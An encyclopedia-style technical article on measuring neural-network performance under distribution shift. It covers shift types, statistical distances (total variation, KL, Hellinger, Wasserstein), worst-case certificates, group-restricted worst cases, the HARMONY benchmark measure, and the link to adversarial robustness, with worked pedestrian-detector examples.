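# Distributional robustness of neural networks: measuring performance at a known distance from the training distribution

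## Held-out accuracy, distribution shift and distances between distributions

Distributional robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps its performance when the data in use come from a different probability distribution than the training data. The concept applies to any statistical model, including neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers fitted to examples. Developers usually score a network on examples held back from the same collection as the training data, so the score measures performance on similar data. It may no longer reflect the network's performance when conditions change, for example when the weather changes, a hospital buys a new scanner or users arrive from another country.

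The training distribution, P, produced the training examples. A shifted distribution, Q, is a different one on which someone tests or uses the trained model. To measure robustness, one picks a measure of performance and a statistical distance, which is a number for how far apart two distributions are, and then measures how performance changes as Q moves away from P. Held-out accuracy, the usual score, is the value at distance zero. Adversarial robustness is a related but different property. It requires the model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters individual inputs to cause an error.

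### What a held-out score estimates

Let f be the trained model and ℓ a loss, a rule that attaches a penalty to each prediction. For accuracy the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the expected loss on fresh data from P,

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where x is an input and y its correct label. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all of P. The held-out score puts an average over n test examples in its place:

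$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together justify the substitution. The test examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 examples by the usual large-sample approximation, and about 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for samples of any size. Neither figure depends on the size of the network or the difficulty of the task.

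None of the three conditions involves the training distribution. The average test loss estimates the expected loss on whatever distribution the test examples came from, so it estimates the expected loss on P only because the developer drew them from P. More test data make the estimate more precise but do not make it apply to other distributions.

Suppose a network detects pedestrians in street images. Its training images are 80% day and 20% night, and it errs on 5% of day images and 30% of night images. On held-out images with the same mix, the error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In winter the mix is 70% day and 30% night, and the error rises to 12.5%. In summer the mix is 90% day and 10% night, and the error falls to 7.5%. The network and its error rates on day and night images are the same in all three cases. Testing on a million more held-out images from the 80/20 mix would make the 10%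 estimate more precise, but it would still underestimate the winter error.

The numbers are invented, but *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) found a real gap between day and night. It compared three sign-recognition models on night images after training them on day images only, on night images only, and on both. With training on day images only, detection collapsed and classification got worse for all three.

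Using a score to predict performance on other data is a separate inference, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, and it needs its own evidence. They examine ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Scores drop a good deal even on closely related image sets, but a model that beats another on ImageNet tends to beat it on other data too, so rankings transfer much better than absolute scores.

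### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Both are distributions over pairs of an input and a label, and the probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The usual classification goes by which factor changes and which stays put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes, but the relation of inputs to labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness change, but a pedestrian is still labelled a pedestrian. The winter and summer mixes above are mild covariate shifts.

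In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people cough. When 1% of the population is sick, a person with a cough has about an 8% chance of having the disease. When 20% is sick, the chance is about 69%. A classifier fitted before the outbreak will therefore miss patients it should now flag.

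Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the correct answer for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a translation system that uses the right word for one region can be wrong in another.

The same textbook describes an extreme case in which a model classifies cats and dogs, and every label flips while the images stay the same. A model with 5% error now has 95% error. The distance between P and Q is zero if it is computed on the images alone. If it is computed on pairs of image and label, and each image has a single correct label, the two distributions have no pair in common and are as different as two distributions can be. A reported distance therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it covers the labels. The example also shows that no model can be robust to every Q. Yu, Liu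 and colleagues (2024) accordingly insist in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that any claim must restrict the type and degree of shift, and a limit on distance is one way to restrict the degree.

The classification assumes that P and Q share the same inputs. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where Q contains inputs that P never produces, P(y | x) is undefined, so we cannot say whether the labelling rule changed there. They instead match the inputs of P with those of Q, keeping the total distance low so that most pairs lie close together, and then compare the labels within each pair. This gives a well-defined number whether or not the inputs overlap, but somebody must first decide what makes two inputs close.

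### Four statistical distances

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) surveys ten ways to measure the distance between two distributions, four of which matter most here. Below, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that P and Q assign to an input x; for continuous inputs, densities and integrals replace probabilities and sums. In the pedestrian example, only the mix of day and night images changes, while the distribution of images within each kind stays the same. We can therefore compute the first three distances by comparing the pair (0.8, 0.2) with (0.7, 0.3) or with (0.9, 0.1).

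Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event A:

$$TV(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

Total variation ranges from 0 to 1. In the example, the event whose probability changes most is "this is a night image", which goes from 0.2 to 0.3 in winter and from 0.2 to 0.1 in summer, so both shifts have total variation 0.1. Since "the model errs" is also an event, the error rate can change by at most the total variation, here ten percentage points. It actually changes by 2.5 points in each season.

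Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is the average, over data from Q, of the logarithm of how much likelier each input is under Q than under P:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

In information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects P and receives Q. With natural logarithms, it is 0.028 for the winter mix and 0.037 for the summer mix. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, with KL(P‖Q) equal to 0.026 for winter and 0.044 for summer. Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, though the literature tends to use the word loosely, because it depends on this order and can violate the triangle inequality (a detour can be shorter than the direct route).

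Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H(P,Q)=\Big(\tfrac12\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The Hellinger distance is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. Taking square roots gives a change more weight where the probabilities are small, so cutting the night share from 0.2 to 0.1 counts for more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.3. The winter mix lies at a distance of about 0.082 from P, and the summer mix at about 0.100. Gibbs and Su leave out the factor ½, so their version runs up to √2 and the same two shifts measure 0.116 and 0.142. A limit from one paper may therefore need rescaling before it is used in another paper's formula.

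Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, needs one more ingredient, a distance d(x, x′) between individual inputs:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,x')].$$

Here γ ranges over all the ways of pairing inputs from P with inputs from Q. If P and Q are two heaps of earth, W is the least work needed to turn P into Q, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If day and night are two points one unit apart, either change of mix moves a tenth of the earth by one unit, so W is 0.1. With real images, W depends on d. If d measures differences in pixel brightness, a dim afternoon is close to night and a sunlit one is far from it.

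The four measures behave very differently when Q contains inputs that P never produces. Suppose 1% of the images come from a thermal camera and the other 99% keep the training mix of day and night images. For a thermal image p(x) is zero, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) has no finite value and KL(Q‖P) is infinite. It would be infinite even with one thermal image in a million. In the other order, KL(P‖Q) is only 0.010. Total variation and Hellinger distance are also small, at 0.01 and 0.071, and reach their maximum of 1 only when P and Q do not overlap at all, as when every image is thermal. Wasserstein distance stays finite and grows with the share of thermal images. If thermal images lie five units from both day and night images, it is 0.05 when 1% of the images are thermal and 5 when all of them are.

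| | Winter mix (70/30) | Summer mix (90/10) | 1% thermal images | All thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1 (maximum) |
| Kullback–Leibler, KL(Q‖P) | 0.028 | 0.037 | infinite | infinite |
| Hellinger | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 1 (maximum) |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Error of the model | 12.5% | 7.5% | 9.9% to 10.9% | anything from 0 to 100% |

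The last row gives the range of possible error rates when nobody has tested the model on thermal images. If 1% of the images are thermal, the error cannot exceed 10.9%, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

For images, non-overlap may be the normal case. In *Wasserstein GAN*, a paper on training networks that generate images, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) consider distributions that each occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. Two such surfaces are unlikely to share more than a negligible part, and Kullback–Leibler divergence is then infinite or undefined. Their example is two parallel line segments. If there is any gap between the segments, total variation is 1 and Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, however wide the gap is. Both are zero when the segments coincide. Wasserstein distance equals the width of the gap. On raw pixels, measures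 that rely on overlap may therefore give the same value for a trivial shift and a severe one.

Wasserstein distance has difficulties too, beyond the need to choose d. The proportions in the pedestrian example are known, but in practice the distance must be estimated from two finite samples. Chen and Xia note that the plain estimate, which treats the samples as if they were the distributions, tends to be too high when inputs have many dimensions, and they construct a corrected one. With the plain estimate, two samples from the same collection of photographs can appear to be some distance apart.

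### Equal distance, unequal effect

The winter and summer mixes are equally far from P by total variation, but the model's accuracy falls by 2.5 points on the winter mix and rises by 2.5 points on the summer mix. The summer mix is also farther from P than the winter mix by Hellinger distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence. Distance measures how much the data changed, but whether the change helps or hurts accuracy depends on where the model is weak, and none of the four formulas includes the model.

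Two shifts can also be the same size by one distance and different sizes by another. Gibbs and Su give a starker example than day and night. They compare two distributions over ten outcomes with the uniform distribution, which gives each outcome probability 0.1. The first puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.1 on each of four others. The second puts 0.2 on each of five. Both are at total variation 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their relative entropies are 1.075 and 0.693. Total variation measures only how much probability has moved, regardless of whether it is concentrated on one outcome or spread over several.

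The disagreement does have limits. Among the bounds that Gibbs and Su collect are two that, with the definitions used here, read

$$H^2\le TV\le\sqrt2\,H\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,TV^2\le KL.$$

A small Hellinger distance or a small Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation, and so a small change in the error rate. A small total variation does not guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the thermal camera example. Wasserstein distance is at most total variation times the largest distance between any two inputs. But a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small total variation, because when inputs can lie arbitrarily close together, Wasserstein distance can approach zero while total variation stays at 1.

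"The accuracy at distance 0.1" does not specify a single number, because many distributions lie at that distance and the model does better on some than on others. One can ask how the model does on one particular Q, such as the winter mix, or how badly it can do on any Q within a chosen distance of P, called the radius ρ. One can also ask how far from P a distribution has to be before the model's performance becomes unacceptable.

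These questions require different evidence. Measuring a model's accuracy on a particular Q requires labelled examples from Q. It also requires a baseline, because models with high held-out accuracy often do well on shifted data too. Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what the held-out accuracy predicts. The worst case within a radius and the distance to failure require no test set from Q. Yu and colleagues count both among the intrinsic properties of a model, which an evaluator can study before any shifted data exist. The evaluator must then consider every distribution that the chosen distance allows, including those that no camera would produce.

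## Robustness as the worst performance within a fixed distance

The developer of a pedestrian detector cannot know which shift the network will encounter. It could be a hard winter, a new camera, a city with dimmer street lights, or a mixture of these that nobody has thought to collect data for. A test set from one shifted distribution measures accuracy only on that distribution. The argument for a worst-case measure is that a safety claim should hold for every distribution the network might plausibly encounter, and that a limit on distance can define which distributions are plausible without listing the shifts.

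The set of all distributions within radius ρ of P is a ball. The worst-case risk of a fixed model f is the highest expected loss over that ball:

$$R_\rho(f)=\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

At ρ = 0 the ball contains only P, so the worst-case risk equals the expected loss under P, which a held-out score estimates. A larger ball contains more distributions, so the worst-case risk cannot fall as ρ grows. A proven upper bound on the worst-case risk is a certificate, because it bounds the expected loss under every Q in the ball.

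The idea comes from operations research. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on inventories. Scarf asked how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand, and chose the quantity that does best against the least favourable demand distribution. In 2013 Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues studied problems in which the unknown is a set of probabilities within a given divergence of an estimate. Machine-learning researchers adopted the method, known as distributionally robust optimization, to train models with low worst-case risk. Yu and colleagues note that worst-case risk can also be used to score a trained model.

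### What a divergence ball contains

Much of this work measures distance with a φ-divergence (the literature usually writes f-divergence),

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\varphi(r)\big],\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)},$$

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Setting φ(r) = r log r gives Kullback–Leibler divergence, and (r − 1)² gives Pearson divergence. Squared Hellinger distance also belongs to the family.

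The ratio r is a weight. A kind of case with r = 2 is twice as common under Q as under P. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) use this to rewrite the worst-case risk as the largest value of E_P[r ℓ] over all weights that average 1 and satisfy the limit on divergence. On a finite test set, the evaluator weights each example. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the worst case as an adversarial reweighting chosen after the losses are known. The worst-case weights are largest on the examples that the model got wrong.

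So a divergence ball mainly contains P with its existing kinds of case in new proportions. For Kullback–Leibler divergence it contains nothing else, since new kinds of case make KL(Q‖P) infinite, as in the thermal camera example. A Hellinger ball does admit new cases, but few of them. If Q replaces a share s of the data with cases that P never produces, Weber and colleagues' formula for mixtures gives H² = 1 − √(1 − s). The largest share that fits within radius ρ is therefore

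$$s=\rho^2(2-\rho^2),$$

which is about 2% at radius 0.1. Balls built on Wasserstein distance differ in that they also let inputs move to new places nearby.

### The Hellinger certificate

Weber and colleagues derive a certificate for the Hellinger ball that treats the network as a black box. The loss only has to lie between 0 and a known maximum M. They define the Hellinger distance as above, with the factor ½.

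The derivation represents the distributions P and Q as vectors, using the functions ψ_P = √p and ψ_Q = √q. Both vectors have length 1, because probabilities sum to 1. Their inner product is 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance, so a small H means that they point in nearly the same direction. Expected values are also inner products. If g = M − ℓ is the amount by which the loss ℓ falls below its maximum M, then E_P[g] is the inner product of ψ_P and gψ_P.

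Next comes the Gram matrix, the table of all inner products among the three vectors ψ_Q, ψ_P and gψ_P. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative. Every entry follows from the distance and from the model's losses on P, except the inner product of ψ_Q with gψ_P. Requiring a non-negative determinant gives a quadratic inequality in that one unknown, and so a lower limit on it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product cannot exceed the product of two lengths, supplies an upper limit that involves the expected value under Q:

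$$(1-H^2)\,\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\sqrt{\big(1-(1-H^2)^2\big)\,\mathbb{V}_P[g]}\;\le\;\langle\psi_Q,\,g\psi_P\rangle\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\;\mathbb{E}_P[g]}.$$

Here V stands for the variance. Comparing the two ends gives a lower bound on E_Q[g], and hence an upper bound on the expected loss under Q. With s as above, and with E and V for the mean and variance of the loss on P, the result is

$$R_\rho(f)\;\le\;E+2\sqrt{s(1-s)\,V}+s\Big[M-E-\frac{V}{M-E}\Big].$$

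The bound holds as long as the radius is small enough that the left-hand end of the previous line is non-negative. At radius zero, s is zero and only the ordinary expected loss remains.

For right-or-wrong scoring, E is the held-out error ε, the variance is ε(1 − ε) and M is 1, so the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon+2\sqrt{s(1-s)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}+s(1-2\varepsilon).$$

For a model with 5% error and a radius of 0.1, s = 0.0199. The three terms are 5.0, 6.1 and 1.8 percentage points, and the certified error is 12.9%. The model reaches this error when every kind of case it gets wrong becomes 2.58 times as common and every kind it gets right becomes about 8% rarer. The resulting distribution is at a Hellinger distance of 0.1, so it is in the ball. For error rates the certificate is therefore exact, and a proof could lower it only by excluding some distributions from the ball.

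Replacing 2% of the data with wholly new cases also gives a distance of 0.1. Even if the model fails on every new case, its error rises only to 0.98 × 5% + 2% = 6.9%. The same radius therefore covers a large increase in the cases the model already gets wrong but only a small proportion of unfamiliar ones. A developer who expects 20% of images to come from a new kind of camera needs a radius of about 0.32. The certified upper bound on error is then 40%, although this change could raise the error to at most 24%.

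All this assumes that the mean and variance of the loss on P are known exactly. A developer has only a sample, so Weber and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the true mean from above, and a similar inequality to do the same for the variance, so that both bounds hold together with a chosen probability. Drawing the ball around the sample would not work, because any continuous distribution lies at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite set of points. If the model gets 500 of 10,000 test examples wrong, using the two upper bounds in the formula raises the certified error at radius 0.1 from 12.9% to about 15.3%, at 99% confidence.

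The certificate applies only within the chosen distance, so a user still has to find out whether the data in use lie within it. This is easy if only the class frequencies change, because the Hellinger distance then depends only on those frequencies. For changes in the inputs, Weber and colleagues call estimating the distance from data largely an open problem.

### How close the certificate comes to measured errors

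Weber and colleagues computed certificates for image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and for a language model that classifies Yelp reviews. Earlier certificates required smooth losses or bounds on how sharply a network's output can change, and such bounds are impractical to compute for large networks. The largest data set in Weber and colleagues' comparison of earlier methods was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The new certificates gave informative limits on error, below the trivial 100%, even for ImageNet.

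An experiment on CIFAR-10 and Yelp tested how loose the limits are. It generated 100,000 shifted class distributions by reducing the number of examples in some classes, removing classes, or adding classes the model had never seen, and compared the model's error on each with the certificate at the corresponding distance. The errors stayed within the certified range but were clearly below its upper limit.

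Weber and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Random sampling is unlikely to find the worst class distribution, and the certificate covers every kind of shift within the radius, while the samples contained only label shifts. A label shift toward cats makes both easy-to-classify and hard-to-classify pictures of cats more common, whereas the worst distribution within the radius puts more weight on the hard ones.

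The pedestrian example has the same gap. For a network with 10% held-out error, the certificate at the distance of the summer mix allows an error of up to 20%, but the network's actual error on the summer mix is 7.5%.

On coloured MNIST the certificate was much closer to the measured error. In the training data the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and the network has to tell the two groups apart. It learns to go by colour and scores perfectly, but fails on the test data, where the colours are swapped. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in varying proportions and found the certificate quite tight, as the formula predicts. With ε = 0 the certified error is s, the share of swapped digits, and a network that gets all of them wrong has exactly that error. The experiment shows that a recognisable shift can reach the worst case, but not how often real shifts come near it.

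### Why the worst case ranks models as held-out accuracy does

The certified error depends on the model only through its held-out error, ε, so two networks with the same ε get the same certificate regardless of which inputs they get wrong. Each entry below is the highest error within the given Hellinger radius.

| Held-out error | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
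| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% |

At every radius, the model with the lower held-out error also has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for φ-divergence balls in general when each prediction is scored as right or wrong, and their proof shows where information about the model is lost.

Start with the worst-case weights r. The loss is 1 on the cases that the model gets wrong and 0 on the rest. Now replace the weights on all the wrong cases by their average, and do the same for the right cases. The weighted error stays the same, since it depends only on the total weight of the wrong cases. The divergence cannot increase, because φ is convex and averaging the inputs of a convex function never raises its average value. So there is always a worst case with just two weights, r₁ for wrong cases and r₀ for right ones, and the problem shrinks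 to

$$\max\;\varepsilon\,r_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad(1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(r_0)+\varepsilon\,\varphi(r_1)\le\rho,\qquad(1-\varepsilon)\,r_0+\varepsilon\,r_1=1.$$

The maximum depends only on ε and ρ, with no further dependence on the images, the labels or the network. It also rises with ε. Suppose that reweighting within the permitted divergence can raise a model's error from 5% to at most 12%. A model with 6% error needs a smaller divergence to reach 12%, so further reweighting can raise its error above 12%. The order of the models is therefore the same as on P, until the radius is so large that the worst-case error is 100% and the models tie.

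This is a serious objection to using the measure to compare classifiers. Anyone who picks the model or training settings with the lowest worst-case error will also pick those with the lowest held-out error. The certificate is still useful because it converts a held-out error into a guarantee at a stated distance, but the conversion is the same for every model.

Training for the worst case has a related problem. Networks are trained on a substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more than less confident ones. Hu and colleagues show that, in binary classification, minimising the worst-case value of such a loss amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. The goal is still the best classifier for P, but training becomes more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear classifiers on eight data sets, worst-case training usually gave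 a higher error than ordinary training, even on the held-out data.

The proof requires that the loss take only two values and that the weights be free to vary from case to case. Each of the two main replies drops one of these conditions.

### Graded losses

If the size of a mistake matters, as in predicting a drug dose, the loss takes many values and the worst case depends on how they are spread. Weber and colleagues' general bound therefore includes the variance of the loss. Suppose two models both have an average loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first has a loss of 0.1 on every case, and the second has a loss of 1 on a tenth of the cases and 0 on the others. At Hellinger radius 0.1, the bound is 0.118 for the first model and 0.200 for the second. Reweighting the existing cases cannot raise the first model's average loss, because all its losses are equal. Its bound is above 0.1 only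 because the ball also allows up to 2% of the cases to be new.

This works when the user cares about the graded loss. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model that is robust in cross-entropy need not be robust in error rate. Unbounded losses cause another problem. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) proves that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a distribution with a finite mean may contain distributions with an infinite mean. The worst-case loss can then be infinite at any radius above zero, however rare extreme losses are in the training data.

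### Shifts between named groups

The other reply is to restrict the ball. Hu and colleagues let the user sort the data into groups, for example by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection. Only the shares of the groups may change, and the mix of easy and hard cases within each group stays fixed. In the pedestrian example, only the proportion of day to night images may change. Network A below is the one from that example. Network B makes more mistakes overall but performs equally well by day and by night.

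| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on day images | 5% | 11% |
| Error on night images | 30% | 11% |
| Held-out error (80% day, 20% night) | 10% | 11% |
| Worst case at Hellinger radius 0.1, unrestricted | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Worst case at the same radius, only the day–night mix changes | 13.1% | 11.0% |

The restricted worst case reverses the ranking. For Pearson divergence and a radius that is not too large, Hu and colleagues show that it splits into two parts:

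$$R_\rho^{\text{groups}}(f)=R_P(f)+\sqrt{\rho}\,\cdot\sqrt{\sum_z P(z)\,\big(R_z(f)-R_P(f)\big)^2}.$$

Here P(z) is the share of group z in the training distribution, and R_z is the model's risk on that group. The second square root is the standard deviation of risk across groups, which Hu and colleagues call the sensitivity. It is 10 percentage points for network A and zero for network B. The winter mix lies at a Pearson divergence of 0.0625, whose square root is 0.25. The formula therefore gives network A a worst case of 10% + 0.25 × 10% = 12.5%, which equals its actual winter error. With only two groups, a real shift can easily be the worst one at its distance.

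Training against this restricted worst case changed the classifiers in Hu and colleagues' experiments but raised their ordinary error. On a letter-recognition task with the classes as groups, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. On satellite images, the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2% and the worst-case error did not improve.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, object that researchers choose the usual balls for mathematical convenience and that the resulting shifts are hard to interpret. In their method, the user supplies a list of attributes Z, such as age, race and income, and a minimum size α, but doesn't need to know which groups matter. Their measure is the model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that Z can define and that makes up at least a share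 α of the data. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the prediction error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. They suggest setting α to the share of the smallest group the user wants to protect. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, α would be 5% in the warfarin data.

Computing the measure takes two steps, because the data contain the loss on each patient but not the average loss for each combination of attributes. The evaluator first trains a second model to predict the loss from Z. The evaluator then averages the predictions over the fraction α of the data where they are highest, and corrects for errors in the second model.

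The worst-case loss depends on the choice of attributes, Z. With α = 20% and day or night as the only attribute, the worst subpopulation for network A is the night images, and the loss is 30%. If Z includes the whole input and its label, the worst 20% of the data contains all of the network's mistakes, so the loss is 10% / 20% = 50%. This value depends only on the held-out error, so the measure collapses again. Li and colleagues call this choice of Z the most conservative.

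Other researchers restrict the ball in different ways. Yu and colleagues describe one method that holds the distribution of chosen variables fixed while others shift, and another that permits changes only along selected links of a causal graph. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) requires the weights to follow a given order, so that, for example, older patients may become relatively more common but not less. Each restriction makes the guarantee more informative by adding an assumption about the future, which must be justified. The original argument for the ball was that nobody can list the shifts in advance, so these methods give up part of its advantage.

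Even with good groups, the error on the worst group may reflect the data more than the model. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested training methods on groups of patients and found none that consistently beat ordinary training on all the data. It also points out that the best achievable score differs between groups. If night images are so dark that no network or person could get below 25% error, a 30% error at night may look like a weakness but is close to the best possible.

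### HARMONY and uneven benchmark scores

Benchmarks for language models raise the same issue, because one score often averages over many topics. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for how evenly a model's performance spreads over the subdomains of a benchmark. Suppose that subdomain i holds a share w_i of the questions, that the model's accuracy on it is a_i, and that its overall accuracy is μ. Each subdomain gets a mass m_i that shrinks as its accuracy departs from the overall one, and HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

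$$m_i\propto w_i\,\exp\!\Big[-\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\Big],\qquad \text{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}m_i\log m_i.$$

Here k is the number of subdomains, and b sets how fast the mass shrinks. Few benchmarks come with suitable subdomains, so the method usually builds them by grouping questions for which the model predicts similar probabilities.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which changes the proportions of the subdomains much as a shift between groups would. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. A PubMedQA score therefore depends a good deal on how many questions of each kind the benchmark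 contains.

Overall scores can also hide topics on which the lower-scoring model does better. On a college physics test, the larger Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% and the smaller Qwen3-4B 58.8%, but the smaller model did better on special relativity (71.4% against 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% against 66.7%). These percentages are consistent with groups of only seven and six questions, in which case the models differ by a single answer in each. Splitting a test into many small groups makes it easy to find one on which any given model looks weak, so the worst score across the groups partly reflects chance.

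Unlike worst-case risk, HARMONY has no radius and gives no bound. Uzunoğlu and colleagues state that it concerns how well a score represents the parts of a benchmark, rather than robustness to outside shifts. It also treats unusually good and unusually bad subdomains alike, and it depends on their sizes. With day and night images as the two subdomains, network A gets 0.39. Network B, whose error is the same on both, gets only 0.72, because 80% of the images are day images. A network that failed on half the day images and half the night images would also get 0.72.

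## Distances that move inputs, and how they relate to adversarial robustness

When a city replaces its traffic cameras, every new image may differ slightly from every training image, and reweighting the training images cannot reproduce that change. Divergence balls mainly contain reweightings of existing cases, so they leave such a change out. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that a divergence depends on how much probability leaves the inputs that P produces, but not on where it goes. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves, so a small Wasserstein ball can contain a shift that changes every image slightly.

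The general definition has an exponent p, which sets how heavily long moves count:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\,[d^{\,p}]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\max_{\gamma}\,d.$$

As before, γ is a way of pairing inputs from P with inputs from Q. W₁ is the average distance between paired inputs, W₂ is the root mean square distance, and W_∞ is the largest distance, each minimized over all pairings. Work on classifiers usually sets the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so that an image can move but its label can't change. A ball of finite radius then contains no distribution with different class frequencies, so the guarantee doesn't cover label shift.

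### Adversarial robustness as a special case

In the standard test of adversarial robustness, the attacker knows the network and may change each image by up to a fixed amount, for example 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, which is hard to see. This test measures the worst case over a W_∞ ball:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\,[\ell(f(x),y)]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\rho}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

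*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. If the only constraint is that no example moves farther than ρ, moving one example doesn't limit how far the others can move, so the attacker can treat each example separately.

When p is finite, the examples share one budget for how far they can move. Suppose a network correctly classifies four images, each with probability 1/4, and the nearest misclassified inputs are 0.02, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.4 away from them, respectively. The table compares a limit of 0.05 on each image's move with a limit of 0.05 on the average move.

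| Distance to an error | Cap of 0.05 on each image | Average budget: share of the image moved | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | becomes an error | 100% | 0.005 |
| 0.06 | stays correct | 100% | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | stays correct | 60% | 0.030 |
| 0.4 | stays correct | 0% | 0 |
| **Accuracy left** | **75%** | **35%** | **0.050 in total** |

The attacker with an average budget uses less than the average on the first image and puts the difference towards moving the second and third. The remaining 0.030 is enough to move only 60% of the third image's probability, which is allowed because a distribution may split an image's probability. In a data set with five copies of each image, the attacker would move all five copies of the first, all five of the second and three of the third, leaving 7 of 20 copies (35%) correctly classified. If every image had to move whole or not at all, accuracy would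 fall only to 50%.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) uses these distances to analyse worst-case error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited budget with the smallest items first and may take part of the last one. With a root-mean-square budget of 0.05, long moves use more of the budget and the accuracy is about 46%. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) states the general rule that, at a fixed radius, the worst-case risk never rises as p grows.

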